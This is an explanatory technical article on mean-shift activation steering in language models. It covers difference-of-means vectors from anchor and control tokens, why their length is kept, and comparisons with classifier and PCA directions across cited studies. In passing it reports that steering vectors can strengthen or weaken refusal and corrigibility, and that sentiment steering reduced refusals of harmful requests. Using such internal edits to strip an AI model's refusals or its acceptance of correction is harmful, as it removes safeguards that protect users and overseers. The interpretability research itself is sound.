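# Mean-shift activation steering: difference-of-means directions from matched token sets, and why their magnitude is kept

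## Activations, directions and steering by addition

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its internal state, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Mean-shift steering, one of the simplest forms, adds a fixed vector to that state. The vector is the average state at words that express a concept minus the average state at words from the same sentences that do not express it. Some related methods rescale the vector to length one before adding it, but mean-shift steering keeps its original length.

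### From text to activations

Almost every large language model is a transformer, the standard architecture for such models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses the word "cat" to show how a transformer processes text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and gives each a number from a fixed vocabulary; "cat" might get 1777. The model replaces that number with a vector, a long list of values learned in training, and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then revises the vector. The model uses the final version to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, such as "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

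Each layer has two parts. Attention fetches information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. In the notation of *Selective Steering* (2026), slightly simplified, a layer updates the vector h at position i like this, where the arrow means "becomes":

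hᵢ ← hᵢ + Attention(Norm(h₁, …, hᵢ))

hᵢ ← hᵢ + MLP(Norm(hᵢ))

Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, so that vector is a running sum. The layer reads a copy of the vector that Norm has rescaled to a standard size. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers communicate only through it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the residual-stream vector h at one layer and one token position.

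In the first equation, attention at position i reads only positions 1 to i, a restriction that matters a good deal for this method. A University of Washington lecture describes how a mask enforces it. Attention computes a score for every pair of positions, and the mask adds minus infinity to the score if the other token comes later and zero otherwise. A softmax then turns the scores into weights, and a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero. The mask is needed because the model has to learn to predict the next token, and looking ahead would give the answer away.

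Attention is causal, so the activation at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activation at "bank" can carry information about the rowing in "she rowed to the bank", but not about the river in "the bank of the river", because "river" comes later. Above the first layer, no activation represents its own token alone. Elhage and colleagues think part of the residual stream at a position is often devoted to information about other tokens, which is one reason they avoid calling it the token's "embedding".

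### Why an added vector stays in the stream

Suppose someone adds a vector αv to an activation halfway up the stack. Every later layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector at that position is

h + αv + (outputs of all later layers).

The added vector αv is one term of the final residual stream sum, so it directly affects the next-token probabilities. It also affects them indirectly, because the later layers receive a stream that contains αv and produce different outputs. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), this additive form makes steering possible.

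A steering vector added to the residual stream persists by default, but a model could in principle remove it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads clear information from the stream by reading it and writing back its negative.

The added vector also affects later tokens, which attend to the steered position and copy part of its content. Attention uses three vectors per token. Queries and keys determine which positions a token attends to, and values hold what it copies. A change to the residual stream alters all three, along with the MLP outputs, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes. Steering may act mostly through the values. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced the effect of vectors that control refusal (a model declining a request) through the components of three models, and found that almost none of the strongest connections ran into queries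 or keys. This evidence covers only refusal, and steering for other concepts could work differently.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that a vector can correspond to a concept is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors learned by an earlier kind of language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". This difference behaves like a gender vector, since adding it to the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "man".

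As it applies to steering, the linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the concept's intensity corresponds to how far the activation extends along that direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness: a model might use one direction for it, and each input then lies more or less far along that direction. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), calls the second part of the hypothesis "Intensity as Scaling" and pairs it with "Composition as Addition", meaning that when several features are present, the model represents them by the sum of their vectors.

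The geometry is short enough to write out. Let u be a unit vector, that is a vector of length one, pointing in the concept's direction. As Braun sets out, any activation splits into a piece along u and a remainder at right angles to it:

h = c·u + r, where c = h·u.

The number c measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding α times a steering vector v that points the same way as u raises c by α times the length of v and leaves the remainder r unchanged. If the hypothesis holds exactly, steering strengthens one concept and does not affect any concept whose direction is at right angles to v. If another concept has a direction w, of length one, that is not at right angles to v, its reading also shifts, by α(v·w). This happens in practice. Braun cites work in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

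Braun judges the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, to be "almost certainly false", and there are clear counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, found features that form circles and showed that moving an activation around the circle changes the model's output predictably. Days of the week form such a circle, so there is no single direction for "more Tuesday". Even for concepts that come in degrees, the effect of moving further along a direction may level off.

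The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are directions, may be too easy to defend. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain that no counterexample can refute it, since a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They want each claim tied to one model, one place in the model, one concept and one dataset. They recount an experiment that shows why the choice of concept matters. Researchers looked for directions that separated white discs from black ones in a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, but accuracy was only 62% to 75%. When they looked for "my disc" against "your disc" instead, accuracy reached 99%. The information had been in the model all along, organised around "mine" and "yours" rather than colour.

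Lee and colleagues also point out that existing theoretical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer, while steering tends to work best in the middle layers, where the case for linear structure rests on experiment. They add that an observer may be able to read a concept off the activations along a direction that the model itself doesn't use. Only an intervention, such as steering, can test whether the model uses it.

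### The steering rule and its history

The rule itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation before the edit, h′ the activation after it, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away. Besides v, the experimenter has to choose the layer, the token positions and α, usually by trying several values.

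*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which computes a steering vector by subtraction. Earlier work had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which was slow and had to be run again for each vector. Activation Addition takes two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", pads the shorter one to the same number of tokens, runs each through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. It then multiplies the difference between the two recordings by a coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream at a chosen position while the model reads a third, unrelated prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, but with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector it continued with a declaration of love. For a vector about weddings in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1,600-dimensional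 activations, the effect was present at the first layer, grew until layer 6 and then declined.

One pair of prompts is not much to go on. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but they are also different words with different habits of use, and the subtraction keeps all of it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with many, often hundreds. In Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one standing for the behaviour of interest (flattering the user, for example) and the other for its opposite. The method reads the activation at the answer letter in both versions, subtracts, and averages over the N pairs in the dataset:

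v = (1/N) Σ (h at the letter for the behaviour − h at the letter for its opposite)

Averaging dilutes whatever is peculiar to a single pair. Panickssery and colleagues then added v at every position after the user's prompt, with a positive or negative multiplier. They tried every layer and chose layer 13 in the smaller of their two models, and they kept the multipliers moderate because large ones damaged the text. Within that range, adding the vector strengthened each of the seven behaviours they tested and subtracting it weakened each of them, as rated by GPT-4. Li and colleagues had used the same kind of mean difference earlier in 2023 to make models more truthful, but they applied it to individual attention heads rather than the residual stream.

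*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) still describes the difference of means as the standard method, but the details vary a lot between papers. That paper averages over all the tokens of a response. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) uses only the last token before the model's reply, then divides the vector by its length so that α alone sets the size of the added vector. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each token's activation from a text that has the desired property with the most similar activation from texts that lack it. This is close to mean-shift steering, except that the comparison tokens come from other texts.

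### The recipe in five steps

Mean-shift steering takes the subtraction of averages from this line of work, reads it at selected tokens, finds its comparison inside the same sentence and leaves the result at full length. The combination has no known single originator. Suppose the concept is joy, and one of the sentences is:

> Ines *closed* the grey *folder*, then **laughed** with **delight**.

1. Mark the anchor tokens, the ones that express the concept. Here they are "laughed" and "delight", in bold.
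2. Choose control tokens in the same sentence that resemble the anchors but do not express the concept. "Closed" and "folder", in italics, are a past-tense verb and a noun, as the anchors are. They also come before the laughter, so under causal attention their activations cannot contain it.
3. Run the sentences through the model, record the activation at every marked token at one layer, and average each set separately. One sentence would give a very noisy vector, so in practice the averages run over many.
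4. Subtract the control mean from the anchor mean. The result is the difference-of-means vector v.
5. While the model generates new text, add αv to its activations at the chosen layer and positions, without rescaling v first.

As an invented example, suppose activations have only two dimensions, and the model gives (5, 6) and (7, 4) at the anchor tokens "laughed" and "delight", and (1, 5) and (3, 5) at the control tokens "closed" and "folder". The anchor mean is (6, 5) and the control mean is (2, 5), so v is (4, 0). Its second component is zero because both sets have the same average in that dimension. With α = 1, an activation of (3, 8) in some new text becomes (7, 8). If v had first been scaled to length one, the same α would have moved the activation only to (4, 8). The raw vector's length of 4 is the distance between the two means in this model, so adding v once to the control mean gives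 exactly the anchor mean.

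## What the difference of two means estimates

In the joy example, the second coordinate cancelled because the anchors and controls happened to have the same average on it. Real activations carry much more than one concept, so what v contains depends on what the two sets of tokens have in common.

With μ₊ for the anchor mean and μ₋ for the control mean at a given layer,

v = μ₊ − μ₋

### What cancels and what stays

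To see what v contains, suppose that the activation at token i is a sum of four vectors:

hᵢ = m + sᵢ + cᵢ + eᵢ

Here m is the part that all activations at the layer share, sᵢ is the sentence component (topic, style and so on), cᵢ is the concept component, and eᵢ is noise, meaning everything else, including the token's own identity. Averaging each set and subtracting gives

v = (m − m) + (s̄₊ − s̄₋) + (c̄₊ − c̄₋) + (ē₊ − ē₋)

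where a bar means an average over one of the sets. The shared part m always cancels. The sentence component cancels if it has the same average in both sets. This condition concerns averages and not individual tokens, so a control from one sentence about football can offset an anchor from another. Noise shrinks as the sets grow, but only if it has nothing to do with which set a token is in. If all the anchors were adjectives and all the controls were nouns, the difference between adjectives and nouns would stay in v however many sentences went into it. The concept term that remains is also a difference: if the controls are themselves slightly joyful, v contains less joy.

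A small example shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose activations have two coordinates, topic and concept. The anchors average (3, 2). The controls come from other sentences on other topics and average (1, 0), so v = (2, 2). The cosine of the angle between v and the concept axis (0, 1) is 2/√8, or about 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding v to a new activation raises the topic coordinate as much as the concept coordinate. More sentences of the same kind would not help, because the larger sets would still average 3 and 1 on topic. Controls from the anchors' own sentences would also average about 3 on topic, so v would be close to (0, 2).

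Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this error in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, grouped the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their vector, which is closely related to v, was the mean activation for one concept minus the average of the means for all the concepts. On the skewed set, its cosine with the direction of the overrepresented topic reached 0.85, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583. Xenos and colleagues rescale every vector to length one before adding it, so the drop in score came from the vector's direction, not its length.

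Balance can do the same work as matching, as Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, show for paired examples. Each of their pairs is one question about a persona, recorded once with the answer that fits the persona and once with the other answer. The question is the same both times, so it cancels within every pair. The answers, "Yes" and "No", do not. If t is the difference between the two answer tokens and bᵢ is the part due to the behaviour, then pair i gives

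dᵢ = ±t + bᵢ

with a plus sign where "Yes" fits the persona and a minus sign where "No" does. The ±t term drops out of the mean only because the dataset has 350 pairs of each kind. Had "Yes" been the fitting answer in three-quarters of the pairs, half of t would have stayed in v.

The four-part sum is a simplification, because a concept may be represented differently in different sentences. Joy at a wedding and joy at a football match might share a direction, but each might also add a component of its own. A term like this, which depends on both the concept and the sentence, is called an interaction. Only the anchors have it, so matching the topics doesn't remove it, and v contains its average over the sentences used. If most of those sentences are about weddings, v mainly represents joy at weddings.

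*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) studies a task with three inputs, A, B and C, where the quantity of interest is B − A. It writes each activation as the sum of an overall mean, a separate effect for each input, and interactions among the inputs. The separate effects average to zero over all the cases with the same B − A, so subtracting the averages for two values of B − A gives a difference-of-means vector that comes from the interactions. In this task, the interactions represent the concept itself rather than contaminating the estimate.

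### Pairs and weights

Some papers average the differences within pairs, and others subtract one overall mean from another. With N pairs of an anchor activation aᵢ and a control activation bᵢ, these are the same calculation:

(1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ − (1/N) Σ bᵢ = μ₊ − μ₋

Shuffling the partners at random would leave v unchanged. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that the only requirement is that all the pairs have equal weight. Pairing affects v only through which tokens it includes and how often each one is counted.

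How much each sentence counts in the two means can matter a lot. Suppose sentence P has a topic reading of 4 and contains three anchors and one control, while sentence Q has a topic reading of 0 and contains one anchor and three controls. Pooling all the tokens gives a topic average of 12/4 = 3 for the anchors and 4/4 = 1 for the controls. The difference of means then includes a topic difference of 2, even though every control shares a sentence with an anchor. Averaging within each sentence first gives 2 for both sets, so the topic difference is zero. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* follows earlier work in pooling over individual tokens, so longer texts count for more in its means.

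### Other ways to find a direction

The table compares the difference of means with three other vectors that researchers commonly compute from the same two sets of activations. Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how widely activations scatter around the mean of their own set and which coordinates vary together.

| Vector | What it optimises | When it points along v |
|---|---|---|
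| Difference of means, v | Smallest average squared distance between shifted controls and their anchors | Always |
| Fisher's discriminant, Σ⁻¹v | Largest gap between the means, relative to the scatter within the sets | When v lies along a principal axis of the scatter, for instance if the scatter is equal in all directions |
| Logistic-regression probe | Most accurate predicted probabilities of belonging to the anchor set | As for Fisher's discriminant, if both sets are normally distributed with the same Σ and data are unlimited |
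| First principal component of the paired differences | Largest variance among the differences | When the pairs differ from one another mainly in how far they move along v |

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove the entry for the difference of means. Write dᵢ for the difference in pair i and x for any vector that one might add to every control. Then

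(1/N) Σ ‖dᵢ − x‖² = (1/N) Σ ‖dᵢ − v‖² + ‖v − x‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on x, and the second is zero only when x = v. The best single shift is therefore v at its full length, and rescaling v to length one does worse unless v already has that length. But this holds for averages of any kind, so the contaminated vector (2, 2) in the topic example is optimal in the same sense. The result also concerns distances between activations, not the text a model writes.

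Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression aim at something else, telling the two sets apart, and the best direction for that can be a poor one to add. Take the clean case, v = (0, 2), and suppose that within each set topic has variance 2, concept has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so that tokens with a high topic reading tend to have a high concept reading too. Fisher's discriminant then works out as

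Σ⁻¹v = (−2, 4)

The negative topic coordinate helps detection because it subtracts variation that topic and concept share. The two means are 2 standard deviations apart along v and about 2.8 apart along Σ⁻¹v. But adding (−2, 4) to an activation lowers its topic coordinate by 2 while raising its concept coordinate by 4, even though anchors and controls do not differ in topic.

If logistic regression starts with zero weights, the first step of gradient descent moves them exactly along v, as Im and Li show. Every example has the same influence on that step. Later steps give more weight to the examples that the probe still gets wrong, so the direction drifts away from v.

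Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain how logistic regression can miss the truth direction. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. If the statements vary in the unrelated feature, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce the interference, while the difference of means, v, does not tilt. Marks and Tegmark call a classifier with weights v a "mass-mean" probe. To classify new examples from the same source as the training data, they multiply v by Σ⁻¹, which turns the probe into Fisher's discriminant, but they keep plain v as their candidate for the truth direction.

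Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the same distinction on image classifiers by adding known concepts to the images. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and varied the body parts of cartoon birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and for all three concepts, the difference of means was closer to the true concept direction than the weights of a classifier trained to detect the concept, while that classifier separated the images better. The test somewhat favours the difference of means, because the "true direction" was also a kind of activation difference, computed by comparing images with and without the concept.

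The first principal component can be a much worse estimate. Principal component analysis (PCA) normally starts by subtracting the mean, which here is v, so it discards the vector that mean-shift steering uses. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, no variance would remain and the component would be undefined. *TopoSteer* provides a realistic example in which the differences vary. They form two clusters, around +t and −t, so the direction of largest variance would probably be the difference between "Yes" and "No".

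Skipping the subtraction helps only sometimes. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a version that measures both activations in a pair from their midpoint. This gives half the difference and its negative, which average to zero, so there is no mean to subtract and v still affects the result. But suppose half the pairs differ by (3, 2) and the other half by (−3, 2). Then v is (0, 2), while PCA returns the first axis, perpendicular to v, with or without the subtraction. PCA also doesn't determine the sign, since a component and its negative explain the same variance. *EasySteer* chooses the sign afterwards by checking which set projects further along the component.

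### How much of a detection signal is mean shift

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much a detector loses if it uses only v. They worked with hallucinations, false or unsupported statements by a language model, and took paired factual and hallucinated texts from three datasets. They ran the texts through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated text above a random factual one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset were:

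| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along v alone | 0.834 |
| Position along v and four further directions | 0.891 |
| Fisher's discriminant with a stabilised estimate of Σ | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, all dimensions | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, all dimensions, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing v | 0.499 |

v alone achieves most of the best probe's improvement over chance. Fisher's discriminant, which uses only the same two means and the covariance, closes about 73% of the remaining gap between 0.834 and 0.952. A small neural network, which could have used curved boundaries, never differed from the best probe by more than 0.002.

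Almost any two sets of texts would have produced the fall to 0.499, which Lee, Seo and Lim also read as evidence that the mean shift is necessary. Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023, and Marks and Tegmark restate, that when two classes have equal means, the best linear predictor of the class is a constant. Removing the direction v from the activations makes the means equal, so a linear probe can do no better than a constant, whether the labels mark hallucinations or anything else.

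The same theorem explains why, in the table, the thousands of other dimensions add about 0.12 to AUROC when v is present and nothing when it is absent. The topic coordinate behaved the same way in the Fisher example. It could not distinguish anchors from controls on its own, because both had the same average topic, but combined with the concept coordinate it cancelled some of the scatter. A dimension can improve a detector in this way without being one the model would have to change to write differently.

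The hallucination directions were quite specific to their datasets. Their average cosine was only about 0.12 between datasets, compared with 0.85 between two halves of one dataset split by question category. In a pilot on text a model had generated itself, the paired-example direction scored 0.477, no better than chance. A mean difference can therefore be very stable within one collection of texts and still mostly reflect that collection.

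### Which vector steers best

Detection scores do not show which vector steers best. Im and Li compared the candidates by steering a chat model of 7 billion parameters on seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth-seeking. They extracted every vector at the same layer, chose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each on separate validation questions, and measured the average probability that the steered model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. The difference of means produced the highest probability on all seven. For refusal it reached 87.5%, against 79.2% for the classifier's weights and 64.5% for the first principal component of the differences. For self-awareness the figures were 64.9%, 40.3% and 36.2%. When they subtracted the vectors instead, the difference of means also suppressed all seven behaviours the most.

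The results were less clear on open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, and Im and Li compared the vectors by the gap in ratings between adding and subtracting them. The difference of means had the largest gap on four behaviours and the classifier on three, sometimes by a wide margin. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the gap was 7.58 points on a ten-point scale for the classifier and 2.28 for the difference of means.

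Some of the lead of the difference of means in the multiple-choice comparison could come from its length. Im and Li report that the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to v but was much shorter, because they followed an earlier method and set its length to the standard deviation of the activations along it. A multiplier of at most 3 may not have made up the difference. Any lead that comes from length supports keeping that length, but is not evidence of a better direction.

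Im and Li also looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. Adding v made the model less likely to give that answer on all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's shorter vector made it more likely. Overshooting may explain the drop. Adding v moves the control mean to the anchor mean, so an activation that starts at the anchor mean ends up a full v beyond it, in a region the examples may not cover.

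Marks and Tegmark's test of their truth directions has a similar complication. They computed each direction from one set of true and false statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and added it while a model judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. With directions computed from the statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 in a 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. For the reverse edit in that larger model, from true to false, the difference of means scored 0.89 and logistic regression scored 0.99.

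To make the comparison fair, Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by that direction's own probe. For the difference of means, the scaled vector is v at its original length. For logistic regression, its length is the length of v times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is shorter than v unless they coincide. If the angle was large in the smaller model, the logistic regression edit was much smaller, which would explain part of the gap.

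Xenos and colleagues remove this advantage by rescaling all their additive vectors to length one and tuning the strength of each. The difference of means still beats a method based on principal component analysis (PCA) like Im and Li's, but by less. On personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scores 75.2 out of 100 and the PCA method scores 68.8. Xenos and colleagues' own method, which removes directions along which other concepts also vary, scores 83.1. The ranking may not carry over to other kinds of model. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, PCA-type methods steer best on two datasets with artificial changes such as added watermarks, and classifiers are better at detection.

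### Belrose's worst-case argument

In a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Nora Belrose offers a theoretical reason to add the difference of means even when another direction detects better. The experimenter has labels for a concept, but they may be noisy, or the model may use a slightly different concept. Someone who wants to steer truth, for instance, may have labels that reflect common misconceptions. Suppose the model's own version of the concept is a linear reading of the activation,

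η(h) = β·h + a

where the experimenter knows neither β nor a. Adding a vector u changes this reading by β·u. The edit works, in the minimal sense of moving the concept the right way, if β·u is positive.

Belrose assumes only that η predicts the labels better than a constant would, under any of the usual loss functions. The proof that β·v must then be positive goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose β·v is zero or negative. Then the average reading for the positive examples is no higher than the average for the negative ones.
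2. Replace each example's reading with the average for its class. Because the loss function is convex, this cannot increase the average loss.
3. Replace both class averages with the overall average. This raises the reading for the positives, or leaves it alone, and does the reverse for the negatives, so again the loss cannot increase.
4. The reading is now a constant, and it does at least as well as η. But η was supposed to beat every constant.

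So adding v moves every such reading in the right direction. No other direction has this property, because for any u with a component at right angles to v, some β satisfies the assumption but weights that component negatively enough to make β·u negative. A follow-up EleutherAI post extends the result from adding a concept to erasing one.

The strongest assumption here is that the model reads the concept linearly. Circular features such as days of the week violate it, and the layers above the edit are not linear, so a change in η need not produce a proportional change in the text. The requirement that η beat a constant is much easier to meet, which is a drawback for steering because properties other than the concept can meet it too. In the topic example, where v was (2, 2), a reading of topic alone also predicts which tokens are anchors. It meets this requirement just as well as the concept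 does, so the theorem guarantees that v increases it. The theorem therefore tolerates imperfect labels for the right concept, but it does not prevent v from also increasing a second property that differs between the two sets.

Belrose's theorem also doesn't guarantee an effect of any particular size. β·v must be positive but can be arbitrarily close to zero, so steering along v won't move the concept backwards but may not move it noticeably. If β were known, steering along it would work better, because it changes the reading most for a given vector length. A classifier trained on good labels could therefore beat v, as one did on three of Im and Li's open-ended behaviours. Belrose also compares only vectors of length one, so the theorem supports the direction of v but doesn't establish how far to move along it.

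## Anchor tokens: where in the text the concept is read

Both means depend on which token positions go into them. An anchor token only has to express the concept, which leaves more than one candidate in the sentence about Ines:

> Ines closed the grey folder, **then laughed** with **delight**.

"Delight" names joy, while "laughed" shows somebody being joyful without naming it. The position of "then", just before the joy appears, can be worth reading even though the word itself has nothing to do with joy.

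The difference between naming a concept and enacting it matters most for behaviours. People use the word "flattery" when complaining about it but rarely when flattering someone, so a vector computed at that word might make a model discuss flattery without making it flatter. Naming and enacting overlap more for joy, because joyful writing often uses words for joy.

The argument for reading the activation just before the concept appears is that the model predicts "laughed" while processing "then". When the model has generated the sentence, the activation at "then" must, by the last layer, contain whatever made "laughed" likely. But the activation contains only the model's prediction of what comes next, so if a person wrote the sentence, it may reflect a different continuation, such as Ines locking a drawer.

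### One token for a whole prompt

Many steering vectors are computed without choosing an anchor token within the text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts a word into the prompt "Tell me about …", records the activation at the last token of the prompt, and subtracts the mean activation for 100 unrelated nouns. *Steering Awareness* (2025) does nearly the same with 152 neutral words. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) repeats the usual argument for the last token, which is that under causal attention it has received information from the entire prompt and can serve as a summary.

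The last token of a chat prompt is normally a piece of formatting, and its activation holds whatever attention has copied to it, which need not be a summary of the prompt. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show how much steering depends on which token the vectors come from. All their prompts ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. They computed vectors at each of the four in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tried to steer it towards 512 concepts. They could steer 61.3% of the concepts with vectors from the opening marker, 26.6% from "assistant", 49.3% from the closing marker and 39.9% from the line break.

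No single position worked best for every type of concept. The opening marker worked for 74.5% of fears and the closing marker for only 10.3%, but for moods the closing marker was better, at 99.0% against 72.5%. When Davarmanesh and colleagues chose, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the words evoking the concept, the overall success rate rose to 78.2%. These figures come from a more elaborate way of extracting vectors, but the researchers report a similar trend for the difference of means. When steering fails for a concept, the cause may just be that its vector was read from the wrong token.

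### Averaging over all tokens

The other common practice is to average activations over a whole text. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) averages over every token of nine stories per emotion. *Persona Matters* (2026) takes the activation at the last prompt token and separate averages over the prompt and the response, and steers with the response average.

The drawback of averaging over all tokens is that it dilutes the concept's signal. Suppose a share p of the tokens express the concept, and their activations differ from the rest by a vector δ. The average then moves by only pδ. With two anchors in a passage of 400 tokens, that is δ/200, so the raw vector has the right direction but is 200 times too short. It is also noisier relative to its length. Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise, but not enough to make up for the weaker signal. If the noise is independent from token to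 token, the signal-to-noise ratio is multiplied by √p, here about a 14-fold drop. In a real model the loss is smaller, because tokens after an anchor attend to it and carry some of the concept too.

If every token carries the concept, p is 1 and nothing is lost. A text's language is close to this case. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) computed a vector for each of 12 languages as the mean activation on questions and answers in that language minus the mean on the same material in English. They added each vector while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved school mathematics problems in that language, after worked examples in English. Average accuracy was 61.01% without steering, 65.87% with vectors averaged over all tokens and 59.92% with vectors read at the last token. The all-token average did better in 11 languages and tied in Japanese. Random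 vectors scaled to the length of the all-token ones reached 62.43%, which also beat the last-token vectors. Kirtane and Huang suggest that the last token reflects its position and the closing punctuation more than the language.

Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 ways of reducing a passage to one vector, for 17 concepts and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens. The measure was again AUROC, here for a linear probe separating passages with the concept from passages without it:

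| What the method reads | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best method, based on windows of tokens | 0.7799 |
| All tokens, averaged | 0.7700 |
| Last token | 0.7640 |
| First token | 0.5018 |

The first token scores at chance because it is the same start-of-text marker in every passage. The other methods appear to score almost the same, partly because six easy concepts, such as academic tone, score above 0.90 with nearly any method. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best method scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the last token.

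Hedging, causation and contrast scored around 0.4, which Agarwal attributes to a limit of the models' representations at the layers tested. Dilution could also contribute, because the comparison passage for these concepts was the same text with the relevant words removed or replaced. A pair therefore differs in a handful of words out of several hundred, and none of the 19 methods isolates those words. However, a reference method that weighted tokens by their influence on the result did no better. A probe with nothing to learn should score about 0.5. The lower scores might come from the pairing, because a probe trained on one passage of a pair will tend to give the other, nearly identical passage the same label, which is wrong.

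Better detection did not lead to better steering. The method that ranked second for detection had a steering effect near or below zero in two of the three models, while plain averaging was more consistent. But all the effects were small, and the differences between methods barely exceeded the random variation in generated text, so the benchmark doesn't show which positions produce the best steering vectors.

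### Anchors inside a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and one chain may contain a deduction, a doubt, a change of plan and another deduction. These behaviours are hard to capture with one token per prompt, so Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, read each behaviour where it occurs. They used three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, one based on Llama (8 billion parameters) and two based on Qwen (1.5 and 14 billion).

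In one study, models worked through 500 tasks in ten categories, from formal logic to creative problem-solving, and GPT-4o split their reasoning into labelled stretches. The researchers built vectors for four of the labels: expressing uncertainty, testing an example, adding knowledge, and backtracking (abandoning the current approach for another). From each stretch they took up to ten tokens, including the one just before it starts. That first token is meant to capture the decision to begin the behaviour, and the others are meant to capture its execution. They averaged the activations over the stretches, subtracted the mean for the whole dataset, and rescaled the result to the length of the average activation. When all ten tokens are used, the first has about a tenth of the weight, so the vector mostly represents the execution.

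To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much adding each vector just before a labelled stretch of text would change the model's next-token probabilities. They chose layer 12 in the Llama model for all four behaviours, layers 15 to 18 in the smaller Qwen model and layers 24 to 29 in the larger one. They skipped early layers where a vector closely resembled a token's embedding, because there it would mostly have represented a word. They saw this problem in the Llama model but not in the larger Qwen model.

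They then steered the models on 50 new tasks and measured the share of tokens showing each behaviour. Across the models, adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing made those behaviours more frequent, and subtracting the vectors made them rarer. One weakness is that GPT-4o labelled both the anchors and the evaluation outputs. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes missed a behaviour or labelled one that wasn't there. If it tended to label any sentence starting with "Wait" as backtracking, the vector would partly represent the word "Wait", and the extra "Waits" in the steered text would count as success.

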